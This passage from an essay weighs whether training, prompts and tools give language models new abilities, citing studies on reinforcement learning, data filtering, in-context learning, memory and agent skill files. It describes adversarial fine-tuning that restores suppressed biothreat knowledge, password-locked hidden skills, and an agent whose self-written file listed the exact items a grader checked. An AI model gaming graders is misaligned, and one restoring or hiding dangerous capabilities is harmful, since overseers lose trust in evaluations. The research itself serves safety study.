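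The multiplication account also has a limit. In each of the algebras, a long problem repeats one kind of operation. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes tasks that mix two kinds, insertions and deletions. Training on single insertions and single deletions brought little or no gain on the mixed tasks, and the shortfall persisted as the number of switches grew. Training on the mixed tasks themselves brought a clear gain. Apparently a model can be good at both operations and still have to learn to switch between them.

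Results are worse when training leaves out a basic skill. In an experiment in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), the reinforcement-learning stage left out eight basic skills, a third of the total, and every longer task that used them. Reinforcement learning on the remaining skills didn't bring the missing ones back. Adding multi-step examples that contained them led to a substantial recovery, but adding the missing skills one at a time didn't carry over well to longer tasks.

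In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on what the base model can already do. Qu measures how often the model produces complete solutions before training and how well it performs each part separately. If the model already produces complete solutions, training can amplify them. If it has all the parts but almost never combines them, it has to learn the combination. If it lacks a part, someone will probably have to supply that part first.

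Qu tested this on three small models with two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both types. Qu first gave copies of each model different lessons and then the same reinforcement learning. The table shows how often two of the models solved a problem in a single attempt, before and after the reinforcement learning.

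| Lessons beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| First operation, plus 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% |
| Both, plus 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| Both, plus 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

In the third row, both models performed each operation alone almost perfectly, but neither solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Reinforcement learning then helped Gemma a great deal but didn't help Qwen at all. Qu later found in the records that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 *training* problems at least once before the reinforcement learning began. Those few successes seem to have been enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

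This resembles the sophists' puzzle about the harp, in which the learner has to do what they can't yet do. Aristotle's answer, that a learner must already have some part of the skill, fits Gemma surprisingly well. It fits Qwen less well, because Qwen had both operations and still made no progress. Qwen lacked occasional complete successes, and 100 mixed examples were enough to produce them.

The models in the second row had encountered the second operation only inside longer problems. When asked to perform it alone, they failed almost every time, though they sometimes used it correctly in the middle of a solution. A tester who asked only for the operation by itself would have concluded that the models lacked it.

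Qu's models are tiny and the tasks artificial, and Qu admits that measuring the parts hasn't yet been shown to predict anything beyond what measuring complete solutions predicts. Even so, I find this the most convincing account of the dispute, mainly because it explains both sides' results. On this account, there is unlikely to be a single answer to whether reinforcement learning elicits skills or creates them.

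### Skills kept out and skills suppressed

It is hard to say what was "already there" in most models because nobody knows exactly what their original training contained. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models from scratch, with and without certain material. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The stricter of two filters removed documents containing terms related to biological threats, which made up 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 percent in the final stage. The other, more selective filter sent suspect documents to a second program for review and used less than 1 percent as much computing as training did.

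The tests asked about biology that is harmless in itself but stands in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance on the version that is hardest to answer using shortcuts, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge through *adversarial fine-tuning*, a test in which researchers train a model as someone determined to misuse it might, and measure how far they get. This matters most for models with public weights, which anyone can train further and nobody can recall. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two specialised processors. That is a severe test by the standards of earlier work, but 300 million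 tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' original training text, so the result doesn't show that the knowledge would stay out permanently.

*Unlearning* methods instead try to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of a subject. Before any tampering, it worked about as well as filtering. But O'Brien and colleagues note that other researchers have consistently undone earlier safeguards of this general kind within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and sometimes far fewer.

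In the most telling experiment, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the circuit-broken and filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia articles instead of biology texts. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the biology tests did not change. Since the articles taught the filtered models no biology, the knowledge that came back in the circuit-broken models must have been in their weights all along. Those models had been in second potentiality, blocked by an obstacle that almost any further training could remove.

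Scores need some caution here, since a score can return without the knowledge. On the original version of the biology test, always choosing the longest of four answers gets 46 percent right, where blind guessing gets 25. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that were easiest to game, but they still ran into something strange. When they trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about biology, the models' scores often went up. False documents shouldn't teach true answers, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had picked up better ways of guessing. (Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using relevant facts that someone supplies in the prompt.)

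A commercial developer tried something similar in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, had reduced the cyberattack abilities of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks while trying to preserve general programming skill. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, the model scored 81 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without these measures.

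According to Moonshot, whose account InternetUA also reports, the new model is still better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, even without the removed material. General programming skill probably accounts for much of this, since someone who can read and repair complicated software already has many parts of the skill Moonshot wanted to limit.

There may be another reason. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the models' similar size that the new one uses the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. If Maier is right, Moonshot filtered the data after the base model had learned whatever its original text contained, and the case is much less like *Deep Ignorance* than it first appears. The two scores also don't show how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the missing 9.5 points. For a model with public weights, that may matter more than its score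 at release.

### What it costs to bring a skill back

These cases suggest that a model probably had a skill already if a little fine-tuning brings it out, and probably had to learn it if that takes a great deal. The conditional analysis can accept this test by treating success after light fine-tuning as indirect evidence about the original model. The test also fits the biology cases, where suppressed knowledge came back quickly, even with irrelevant text, while filtered knowledge was hard to train in, even with thousands of steps on relevant text.

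A model that needs little training to gain a skill may not have had it already. The skill may be easy, or the model may learn fast. Qu's models showed no sign of the second operation at first, but used it occasionally after training on 300 mixed examples. A strong model might learn Tarn from a hundred programs without ever having seen the language.

Comparing a model with a twin that never learned a skill can help show whether training restored the skill or taught it. Suppose developers suppress a model's knowledge of Tarn, and it returns after fine-tuning on 40 programs. That number means little by itself, but if a twin that never saw Tarn needs 4,000 programs to reach the same score, the suppressed model kept much of its knowledge. If the twin also needs about 40, there is no reason to think that anything was hidden. The filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* are so useful because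 they are roughly this kind of twin, but few developers can afford to train a large model twice.

A model can also have a skill that takes great effort to bring out. Suppose developers train a model to write Tarn only when the prompt contains a long random password. Guessing the password would take far more effort than teaching Tarn from scratch, even though the model already has the skill. Fine-tuning might unlock it in minutes. So the effort required depends on the method, and needing a lot of it may mean only that nobody has tried the right method.

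The effort it takes to get a skill from a model also can't be measured in a single unit. If a model succeeds once in 400 attempts, getting a success takes about 400 attempts and some way of recognising it. Fine-tuning requires computing and examples that someone has to write or find. Many people could get the 17 hours of computing used in the biology attack, but they might not be able to get 300 million tokens of suitable text.

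The content of the recovery training is often a better clue to whether a skill was already there than the amount of training. If training on unrelated encyclopedia articles restores a model's knowledge of biology, that knowledge can't have come from the articles, but when a weaker model improves after training on a stronger model's solutions, the improvement may well have come from the solutions. Reinforcement learning is harder to judge this way because each reward carries very little information, but many rewards together can carry a lot.

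None of this draws a sharp line between skills a model already had and skills that training gave it, and I doubt there is one. The twin in the Tarn example could have seen no Tarn programs, or ten, or a thousand, and the amount of training it needed to relearn Tarn would presumably fall gradually as that number rose. A model's chance of solving a problem can likewise take any value between zero and one. Qu sets thresholds for sorting models into types but treats them as choices to declare in advance, and says the right values depend on the training method and the number of attempts it allows. Gemma's 6 solved problems out of 2,000 would look like nothing on most tests, but they were enough for reinforcement learning to work with.

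## Does a model gain an ability by learning from its prompt?

A model that couldn't write Tarn may start writing it after a user pastes its manual into the prompt, even though the model's weights stay the same. Researchers call this *in-context learning*: doing a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt. It isn't obvious that the model learns anything, though, because the prompt may only show it which of its existing skills to use.

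### Recognising a task and learning one

A language model writes one token at a time, calculating each from the prompt and the tokens it has already written. Its weights stay the same throughout. A mechanism called *attention* lets it use results it computed for earlier tokens, so a rule near the start of a manual can affect a program the model writes much later. These intermediate results depend on the prompt, and they are the only thing inside the model that changes when it reads a manual.

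Early research on in-context learning used short lists of examples. A user might give a model sixteen film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a seventeenth without a label. Models often label the last review correctly. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) asked whether models do this by learning from the examples how the labels match the reviews. They replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones and tested 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, on up to 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions.

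A person could not have learned the task from those examples, but the models' scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. In three of four further comparisons, even labels that were always wrong preserved at least 92 percent of the benefit of having examples. In many of the models, scores fell more with other changes, by 3 to 16 points when the example texts came from an unrelated source and by 5 to 16 points when random English words replaced the usual labels. The examples mainly showed the models what sort of text to expect and which answers were allowed. The models could already distinguish good reviews from bad ones, so the examples did more to bring out an existing ability than to teach a new one.

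*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) named two ways a model could use the examples in its prompt. In *task recognition*, the model identifies a familiar task from the inputs and labels, without using how they are paired, and applies what it learned in training. In *task learning*, it learns a new rule from the pairs. Researchers can test for task learning by using meaningless symbols as labels and randomly choosing what each one means in each prompt. If @ means "positive" in one prompt and "negative" in the next, the model can't determine the symbol's meaning from training, so it has to use the examples.

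Models have both abilities, but the two don't always develop together. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that they compete during training, and that in-context learning tends to be worse when the competition is stronger.

The random-label result came from models far weaker than today's, which had probably seen many film reviews in training. It is weak evidence of what a current model can get from a long manual for a language it has never seen. Newer tests use unfamiliar material and divide the problem into more parts. *CLBench-V* (2026), which uses images and documents, has separate levels for finding evidence in the material, applying new information from it and learning new knowledge that it defines.

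### One grammar book

Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, has "virtually no web presence" (*Cartridges*, 2025), so language models can have learned almost nothing about it in training. For a test called Machine Translation from One Book, published in 2024, Tanzer and colleagues gave models a linguist's 500-page grammar of Kalamang, or long extracts from it, along with a word list and about 375 translated sentences. The models then had to translate between Kalamang and English. They did fairly well, though not as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. The results seemed to show that a model could learn a language by reading a book about it.

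Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, point out several weaknesses in this experiment. It used only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and the person may have kept learning from the test sentences. More importantly, a grammar book contains both explanations and translated examples, and the experiment couldn't show which had helped.

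Aycock and colleagues separated the two and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how much its characters and words overlapped with those of a correct translation.

| Material in the prompt | Tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
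| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences, reformatted with word-by-word notes | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but accounted for nearly all of its benefit. The model translated into English slightly better without the explanations. When translating into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples alone, but this gap shrank to 0.7 when the examples were in a tidier format. Aycock and colleagues could predict the scores from how many of the words in the test sentences also appeared in the prompt, and the explanations had no significant effect beyond the extra words they contained. A prompt of only about 800 tokens, with examples chosen to resemble the words in each test sentence, scored 38.9 into Kalamang, higher than the whole book.

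Grammatical information did help with a grammar task, in which Gemini had to pick the genuine Kalamang sentence from a pair where the other was scrambled. Adding a structured list of the language's grammatical features to the examples improved Gemini's accuracy by up to 3 points.

So the model did learn from the prompt, since it couldn't have learned what the Kalamang words meant in training. But it seems to have learned mostly words and patterns, and it already knew how to translate. Someone who had learned the grammar should also be able to build a sentence unlike any of the examples. Either kind of learning could produce the same translation score, so the experiment doesn't show that the model learned Kalamang from a grammar book. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a fairly light model even in 2024, and current models may use explanations much better. Aycock and colleagues say that their results don't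 show that models can't understand books in general.

They also fine-tuned a small translation model on the book's example sentences, which took an hour on one processor. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang and 28.6 into English, so for this task the training worked about as well as a very long prompt. Unlike a prompted model, the fine-tuned model can still translate Kalamang the next day without being given the material again.

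### Invented laws and new manuals

Translation is a narrow test because the model can already use the words once it has them. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of learning. Experts wrote or collected 500 sets of material containing knowledge that models were very unlikely to have encountered, such as the laws of a fictional country, the syntax of a new programming language or the records of an experiment. Each set came with up to 12 tasks. Without the material, a model solved less than 1 percent of the tasks.

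With the material, the ten models tested solved 17.2 percent of the tasks on average. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent. These were leading models in 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the scores no longer show what AI can do. The scores were also low partly because the marking was strict. Each task had 16.6 criteria on average, and a model that failed any one of them got no credit for the task. If a model meets each of 17 criteria 92 percent of the time, independently, it will meet all of them only about 24 percent of the time. A model could therefore learn most of what a manual taught and still get a low score.

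In more than half of its failures, GPT-5.1 had ignored something in the material, and in 61.5 percent it had misapplied something (many answers did both). In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and told the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command because the manual didn't list it, but the alternative it wrote left out the request for airspace clearance, which the manual required.

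The experts appear to have supplied nearly all the information the models needed. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) checked about 17,500 specification items, which are individual requirements that an answer should meet. It traced 95.5 percent of them to the task or its material, and found only 0.4 percent that couldn't be derived from either. The remaining extracts were too short to judge. Twelve methods meant to help models use the material brought only limited gains over putting all of it in the prompt. Messier material, such as group chats and personal records, is harder still. On *CL-bench Life* (2026), which uses material of this kind, the best of ten models solved 19.3 percent of the tasks.

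The models in *CL-bench* did worst when they had to work out a rule from data or a simulated environment, solving about 12 percent of such tasks. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, explains that this is a separate ability because a system might learn and perfectly apply any rule stated in full, yet have no procedure for finding the same rule from observations, even when only one rule fits them. A model might therefore learn Tarn from the manual but not from a folder of uncommented programs.

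A model's ability to learn from its prompt also limits what developers can achieve by withholding knowledge from it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use information about biological threats when it was in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The filter had removed the knowledge but not the models' ability to read about biology and apply what they read.

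### The collapse objection

A sceptic could say that the filtered models didn't acquire anything, because they already had the ability to answer biology questions with the right text before anyone gave it to them. In the same way, a model that reads the Tarn manual and writes a program may have had the ability to write Tarn *given the manual* all along. Receiving the manual let the model exercise that ability, as a builder can start to build when the bricks arrive.

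If this is right, the model was in second potentiality from the start and never moved there from first potentiality. The same argument would also let us say that an illiterate child already has the ability to read given a teacher and three years of lessons. Every ability that can be acquired would then count as one already possessed, with a longer list of conditions, and there would be no distinction between first and second potentiality.

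The objection is more plausible for models than for children. Learning to read changes a child permanently, but reading the manual does not change the model's weights. Dou and colleagues also give the sceptic some support, since they hold that only the knowledge in their tests is new and that the model already has the reasoning ability.

The sceptic can accept the obvious reply that the manual may be missing. Someone who needs a Tarn program but has no manual can't get one from a model that needs the manual to write it, and the scores of under 1 percent without the material show how much can depend on this. So "can write Tarn" and "can write Tarn given the manual" are different claims. But this difference doesn't show that reading the manual turns a model of the second kind into one of the first.

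If a manual only supplied material for an ability the model already had, as bricks do for a builder, a competent model should succeed whenever the manual was complete. The material in *CL-bench* was nearly always complete, yet the models usually failed. A sceptic could answer that they had the conditional ability, but unreliably. That's true but incomplete, because explaining the unreliability means describing what happened between receiving the manual and using it, such as the model overlooking or misunderstanding a rule. A tester could check for this intermediate step by setting many tasks on the same manual. A model that had misread a rule should fail every task that needs that rule and pass the others, while a model that was merely careless should fail more or less at random.

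The sceptic has the most trouble explaining what the model loses afterwards. Suppose the model writes Tarn all afternoon, and the next morning the user opens a new session and asks for another program without including the manual. The model can't write it. It still has the ability to write Tarn given the manual, because it will succeed again if the user pastes the manual in. So it must have lost something else overnight.

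The sceptic's claim that the model lost only the manual is sometimes fair, but by the end of an afternoon the prompt also contains the model's own programs, the error messages they produced and the corrections. The user could delete the manual, leave everything else and ask for a new program. If the model fails, it was probably looking up each rule as it went. If it succeeds, it has some ability to use Tarn that no longer depends on the manual. The Kalamang results suggest that a model might well succeed, since translated examples helped Gemini nearly as much as the whole book did.

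The sceptic's objection also describes the model's second-order ability in other words without getting rid of it. Suppose a model can write Tarn given the Tarn manual, play a new board game given its rules and run a machine given its handbook. What these have in common is naturally called an ability to learn from written instructions, which is a second-order ability. Kenny's distinction between an ability and its exercise helps to keep the two levels apart. Suppose a user pastes in the manual and asks the model only to confirm that it has read it. The model has then exercised its ability to learn from instructions and is ready to exercise an ability to write Tarn, but hasn't yet done so.

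Wu recommends that any claim about a capacity specify its bearer, the time, the range of tasks, the inputs and the resources. Doing so settles much of the dispute. The sceptic is right if the bearer is the weights alone, because their abilities stayed the same throughout. But if the bearer is the model together with the current contents of its prompt, it gained an ability when the manual entered the prompt and lost it when the session closed.

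### Keeping what was learned

A skill is much more useful if it lasts beyond the session in which the model acquired it. Research on *continual learning* asks how systems can keep improving with experience without losing what they could do before. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) writes the general case as

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for whatever the system stores outside them, e for the system's latest experience, and U for the procedure that updates θ and s. Fine-tuning changes θ. A system with frozen weights can change only s, for example by writing notes, saving procedures or keeping a record of the whole conversation.

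Training and prompting both have drawbacks. Training a network on new material can overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem researchers described as early as 1989 and now call *catastrophic forgetting*. Adding stored text to the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, but the text takes up room and the model has to process it again each time. Researchers have used the Kalamang book to test ways around these limits of prompting. *SIEVE* (2026) presents a method for training a text's contents into the weights with little data, while *Cartridges* turns a long text into a compact form that a model can load repeatedly.

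To tell whether a system has benefited from its past, a tester can run it again without that past. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, did this for several kinds of memory. (Their test is separate from *CL-bench*, despite the similar name.) In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names and inconsistent formats. Some prices are in cents and others in dollars, for example. An agent that remembers these oddities needs fewer exploratory queries for each new question. For every question, the researchers compared the agent's score with the score of an identical agent that had seen none of the earlier ones. They then averaged the scores and divided the difference by the largest improvement possible:

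gain = (score with history − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it, its gain is 15/60, or 25 percent. Across six tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4 percent, with the whole history kept in its prompt.

That simple method usually matched or beat systems designed to manage memory. When Sonnet 4.6 kept its own notes instead, its gain was 18.2 percent. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, notes reduced the gain from 20.1 to 7.8 percent. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained slightly more from notes than from the full history. Mem0, a program that automatically extracts memories and retrieves the relevant ones, equalled the full history with GPT-5.4 in the paper. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* in late November 2026, it was ahead by 22.4 to 18.9 percent. Many of these differences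 are within the margin of error, and the newest models on the leaderboard are several months old. It seems safe to say only that a special memory system doesn't guarantee better learning.

Keeping the full history is also an odd form of memory, because it retains what the model learned mainly by never ending the session. That works for a few dozen questions, but eventually the record becomes too long or takes too much compute to process.

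Memory can also do harm. Halfway through the database task, Asawa and colleagues renamed tables and changed formats, so some of what an agent had learned was now wrong. Agents often held on to mistaken beliefs despite feedback that their answers were incorrect. The researchers therefore measured the gain on the first problem after such a change separately from the gain on the problems that followed. Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes carried over the most from before the change but adapted less well afterwards. GPT-5.4 with its full history carried over almost nothing, so it lost the skill even though the record of its earlier work was still in its prompt.

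*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tested newer models on office and technical work. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments, with later ones building on earlier ones. One engineering task begins with listing the faults that a chip's suppliers have fixed and ends with writing a notice to customers about those faults. The weights stayed frozen, but the systems could carry stored information from one task to the next. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in its Claude Code software, passed 47.7 percent of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3 percent of the tasks. In the version that produced these figures, a system that failed got feedback and one more try, which raised completion rates by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

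These percentages aren't comparable with the gains that Asawa and colleagues report. A completion rate includes work the system could have done without learning, and a system that fails the first assignment automatically fails the other four. The exam shows how well recent systems handle long projects, but comparing a system's results with and without memory gives better evidence that it has learned.

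### Was the lost skill ever a second potentiality?

Losing a skill doesn't prove that one never had it, since a builder who forgets the art was still a builder before. If a patient with amnesia learns a card game after breakfast, plays it well all morning and has forgotten it by dinner, it would be strange to deny that the patient knew how to play at eleven o'clock. It would be just as strange to deny that a model has an ability during a session in which it passes Aristotle's builder test, even if it loses the ability when the session ends.

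But Aristotle's distinction in the *Categories* between states and conditions counts against the model. States are lasting and hard to change, as knowledge is, while conditions change easily, as warmth and illness usually do. He adds that someone with even a modest grasp of a science normally keeps it unless illness or some other great change intervenes. By this standard, a skill that disappears whenever a user closes a window seems more like a condition than a state. One could then say that the model never had the art of writing Tarn, even while it was able to write it.

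Aristotle doesn't say how long a state has to last, and sessions no longer have a standard length. One may last a minute, and another may last days while an agent works on a single project. It would be arbitrary to deny that the agent has a skill it has used reliably since Monday just because someone will delete its files on Friday. Wu makes a related point with two systems that learn the same rule and give the same answers until the session ends, when only one keeps a copy of the rule. The systems differ in retention, but Wu doesn't conclude that the one without a copy never acquired the rule.

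So it seems best to say that the model with its prompt had a fragile second potentiality, and that the weights alone never had one. This applies when the model can work without consulting the manual. When it has to consult the manual for every line, it is more like a tourist with a phrasebook, and most people wouldn't say that the tourist speaks the language.

An agent that reads yesterday's saved notes before it starts work could be remembering Tarn or learning it again very quickly. These are different for a person, who can remember without rereading anything. A language model draws on its whole prompt for every token it writes, so rereading is much closer to its ordinary way of remembering. In practice, it matters whether a person has to act. The agent starts the day able to write Tarn if the notes load automatically, but if someone has to find the manual and paste it in again, the model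 starts in first potentiality, just as it did before the first session.

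## Can a system extend its abilities with tools and resources?

An agent that reloads its notes every morning depends on something outside its weights, as does an agent with a calculator, a web browser or a bank account. Suppose someone asks an agent to transcribe the speech in an hour of Georgian radio, and its model can handle text but not sound. The agent may already be connected to a transcription program. If not, it might find one online or write one. It might also spend money on another solution, such as hiring a Georgian speaker.

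All of these could produce the same transcript, but they differ in what the agent needs at the start and in who or what ends up with the ability to transcribe.

### A tool already connected

If the program is connected, nothing needs to be added before work can start, so by Aristotle's strict test the model and the program together are in second potentiality. The model alone still can't transcribe. It contributes the ability to use the program, which includes running it on the right file and detecting when the output is nonsense. A tester could measure how much this ability matters by connecting the same program to a much weaker model. If the transcripts are just as good, their quality depends almost entirely on the program.

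Researchers have studied one kind of add-on in detail, the *agent skill*. This is a folder containing a file of plain-language instructions, and often small programs and reference documents, so it is partly a manual and partly a tool. Here, "skill file" means the whole folder, to avoid confusion with skills in the ordinary sense. An agent first sees only each skill file's name and a short description, then opens the ones it judges useful.

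In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much these files help. They gave 87 professional tasks to 18 combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software that connects a model to its files and tools. Each combination tried every task with and without skill files written by people, and a program marked the results. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. One task was to analyse hedge funds' filings with the US financial regulator. No model could do it unaided, but with a file explaining the regulator's database and the layout of the filings, the pass rate was 68.5 percent.

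A skill file can also contain so much of the answer that the agent has little left to do. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by rejecting files that included expected outputs or numbers specific to a task. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, think that some of the files still reveal too much. In their example, the task is to find the days on which rivers flooded. One file explains how to download the water levels, another gives the exact web address of the flood thresholds, and a third contains code for counting the days. An agent that passes with this much help is much like the person whose Georgian translator dictates the answer.

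The harness matters too. With the same skill files, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 60.8 percent of the time in Google's own harness and 52.8 percent in another, OpenHands. Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar gap, while GPT-5.5 did about equally well in both harnesses it used. So the 60.8 percent pass rate belongs to the weights, harness and files together, and there is no reason to expect the same weights to match it with a different harness or different files.

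Adding a tool can make a system perform worse. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the skill files, by up to 7.4 points. Li and colleagues found that some files prescribed a method too elaborate for the task, or kept the agent from using a better method it would have used by default.

### A tool the system has to find

An agent with internet access but no transcription program can search for one, choose it and install it. This is a second-order ability, and it depends on someone else having made the program and being willing to share or sell it. If the only supplier shuts down, the agent loses this ability even though the agent itself hasn't changed, like the key whose lock someone has changed.

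If an agent lacks a program that is free and installs with one command, it is hardly worse off than an agent that already has it. A paid program is harder to get, since the agent needs money and perhaps a person's approval. Even when everything is free, the agent has to recognise what it needs.

Liu and colleagues tested this by collecting 34,198 skill files from public sources. They ran agents on 84 of the SkillsBench tasks, three times each, and made the right files progressively harder to get. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

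| What the agent had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The right files, with an order to open them all | 55.4% |
| The right files, to open or ignore | 51.2% |
| The right files mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| A search of the whole collection, including the right files | 40.1% |
| A search of the collection without the right files | 38.4% |
| No skill files | 35.4% |

The pass rate falls by 17 points between the first row and the fifth, and about 12 of those points are lost before the agent has to search for anything. The agent already had the right files, but it opened all of them in only 49 percent of runs, and in 31 percent when irrelevant files were mixed in. Li and colleagues, whose tests included newer models, found that agents usually opened the files and tended to fail later. Opening a file also doesn't guarantee success. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 opened files far more readily than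 Claude did, yet it scored about the same whether or not it was told to open them.

Searching was itself a skill. An agent that wrote its own queries, looked at the results and tried again got 65.5 percent of the right files into its top five, compared with 47 percent for a single automatic query. When the collection no longer contained the right files, Kimi K2.5 and another model, Qwen3.5, scored slightly lower than they had with no files. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that poor files mislead weaker models. But the differences are at most 2 points on 252 runs, so chance could easily explain them. Chance could also explain much of Claude's 3-point gain.

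Agents did better when they first explored the task and rewrote the files they had found to suit that task. On a separate benchmark of computer tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, searching and rewriting together raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7 to 65.5 percent. So a system can still benefit from an imperfect tool if it can adapt the tool, and adapting a tool is close to building one.

### A tool the system builds

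The best-known early case is Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft. Wang, Xie and colleagues built it by connecting OpenAI's GPT-4 to the game and having it write short programs for tasks such as making a pickaxe or fighting a zombie. The game returned error messages and the state of the world, and a second call to GPT-4 checked whether the task was complete. When a program worked, Voyager stored it in a library and could reuse it in more complicated programs later. Voyager obtained 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents, and could use its library in a new world.

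GPT-4's weights never changed, so everything Voyager kept was in the library. The library even helped a different agent, AutoGPT, when the researchers gave it a copy. This suggests that the ability to *make* the tools belonged to GPT-4 together with the game and the checking procedure, and that the finished programs were tools like any others, usable even by an agent that could never have written them.

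It is less clear why a tool that a model makes for itself should help. A file of instructions that the model writes from memory contains only what the model could already produce. It may save time or keep the work organised, but it can't supply a missing fact. If the model tries things out before writing the file, it can include information from those trials that wasn't in its weights. Voyager wrote its programs this way. If this is right, self-made tools should help much more when the system has tested them.

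The evidence from skill files mostly supports this. Li and colleagues had an agent write skill files for a task in one session, then try to solve the task with them in a fresh session. In the first session, the agent could inspect the working environment but was told not to solve the task. The systems they tested did worse with these files than with none, but did much better with files written by people.

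| Model and harness | No files | Self-written files | Files by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Li and colleagues read through some of the runs to find out why. In the first session of one run, the agent asserted that a 3D scan used millimetres and wrote this into the skill file as a warning. In later sessions it relied on the file and got a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand, although every other step was correct. The file written by people included a warning against assuming millimetres. (Ten days after these runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the marking to accept the millimetre reading too, so the mistake was at least understandable.) In another run, the agent used up the session writing the skill file before it had handed in any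 solution. One rare success was a kind of cheating, since the file listed the exact items that the marking program would check.

But bad content can't be the whole explanation. In 10 of the 12 runs with GPT-5.5 and Gemini that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened the self-written files, so their content couldn't have misled it. The table therefore probably exaggerates how bad the files were. The deficit was also much smaller in an earlier version of the benchmark, averaging 1.3 points according to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills. The files brought no benefit in either version, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

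Revising the files without outside feedback doesn't reliably solve the problem. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) cites an experiment with another benchmark, SkillLearnBench, in which an agent revised its own skill files over four rounds based on its own runs. Accuracy rose, then fell. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of systems that build libraries of skill files, concludes that a library usually works better when something stronger than the agent's own proposal determines which skills are added. The survey adds that some checking is usually better than none, but more isn't always better.

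With proper testing, self-made files can beat those written by people. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, had an agent run a task with its current skill file, work out from the record why it failed, propose a change and test the new version. A separate reviewer, which couldn't see the agent's reasoning, rejected changes that made no real difference. The agent got up to four new versions per task. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, the resulting files gave a pass rate of 60.7 percent, compared with 56.4 percent for the files written by people. (These figures don't line up with those of Li and colleagues, because the models differ and, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out, the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions.)

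The agent that improved the files and the agent that worked with them both used GPT-6 Luna. No stronger teacher was involved, so the improvement must have come from the trials and the scores. This is much more like reinforcement learning than distillation.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

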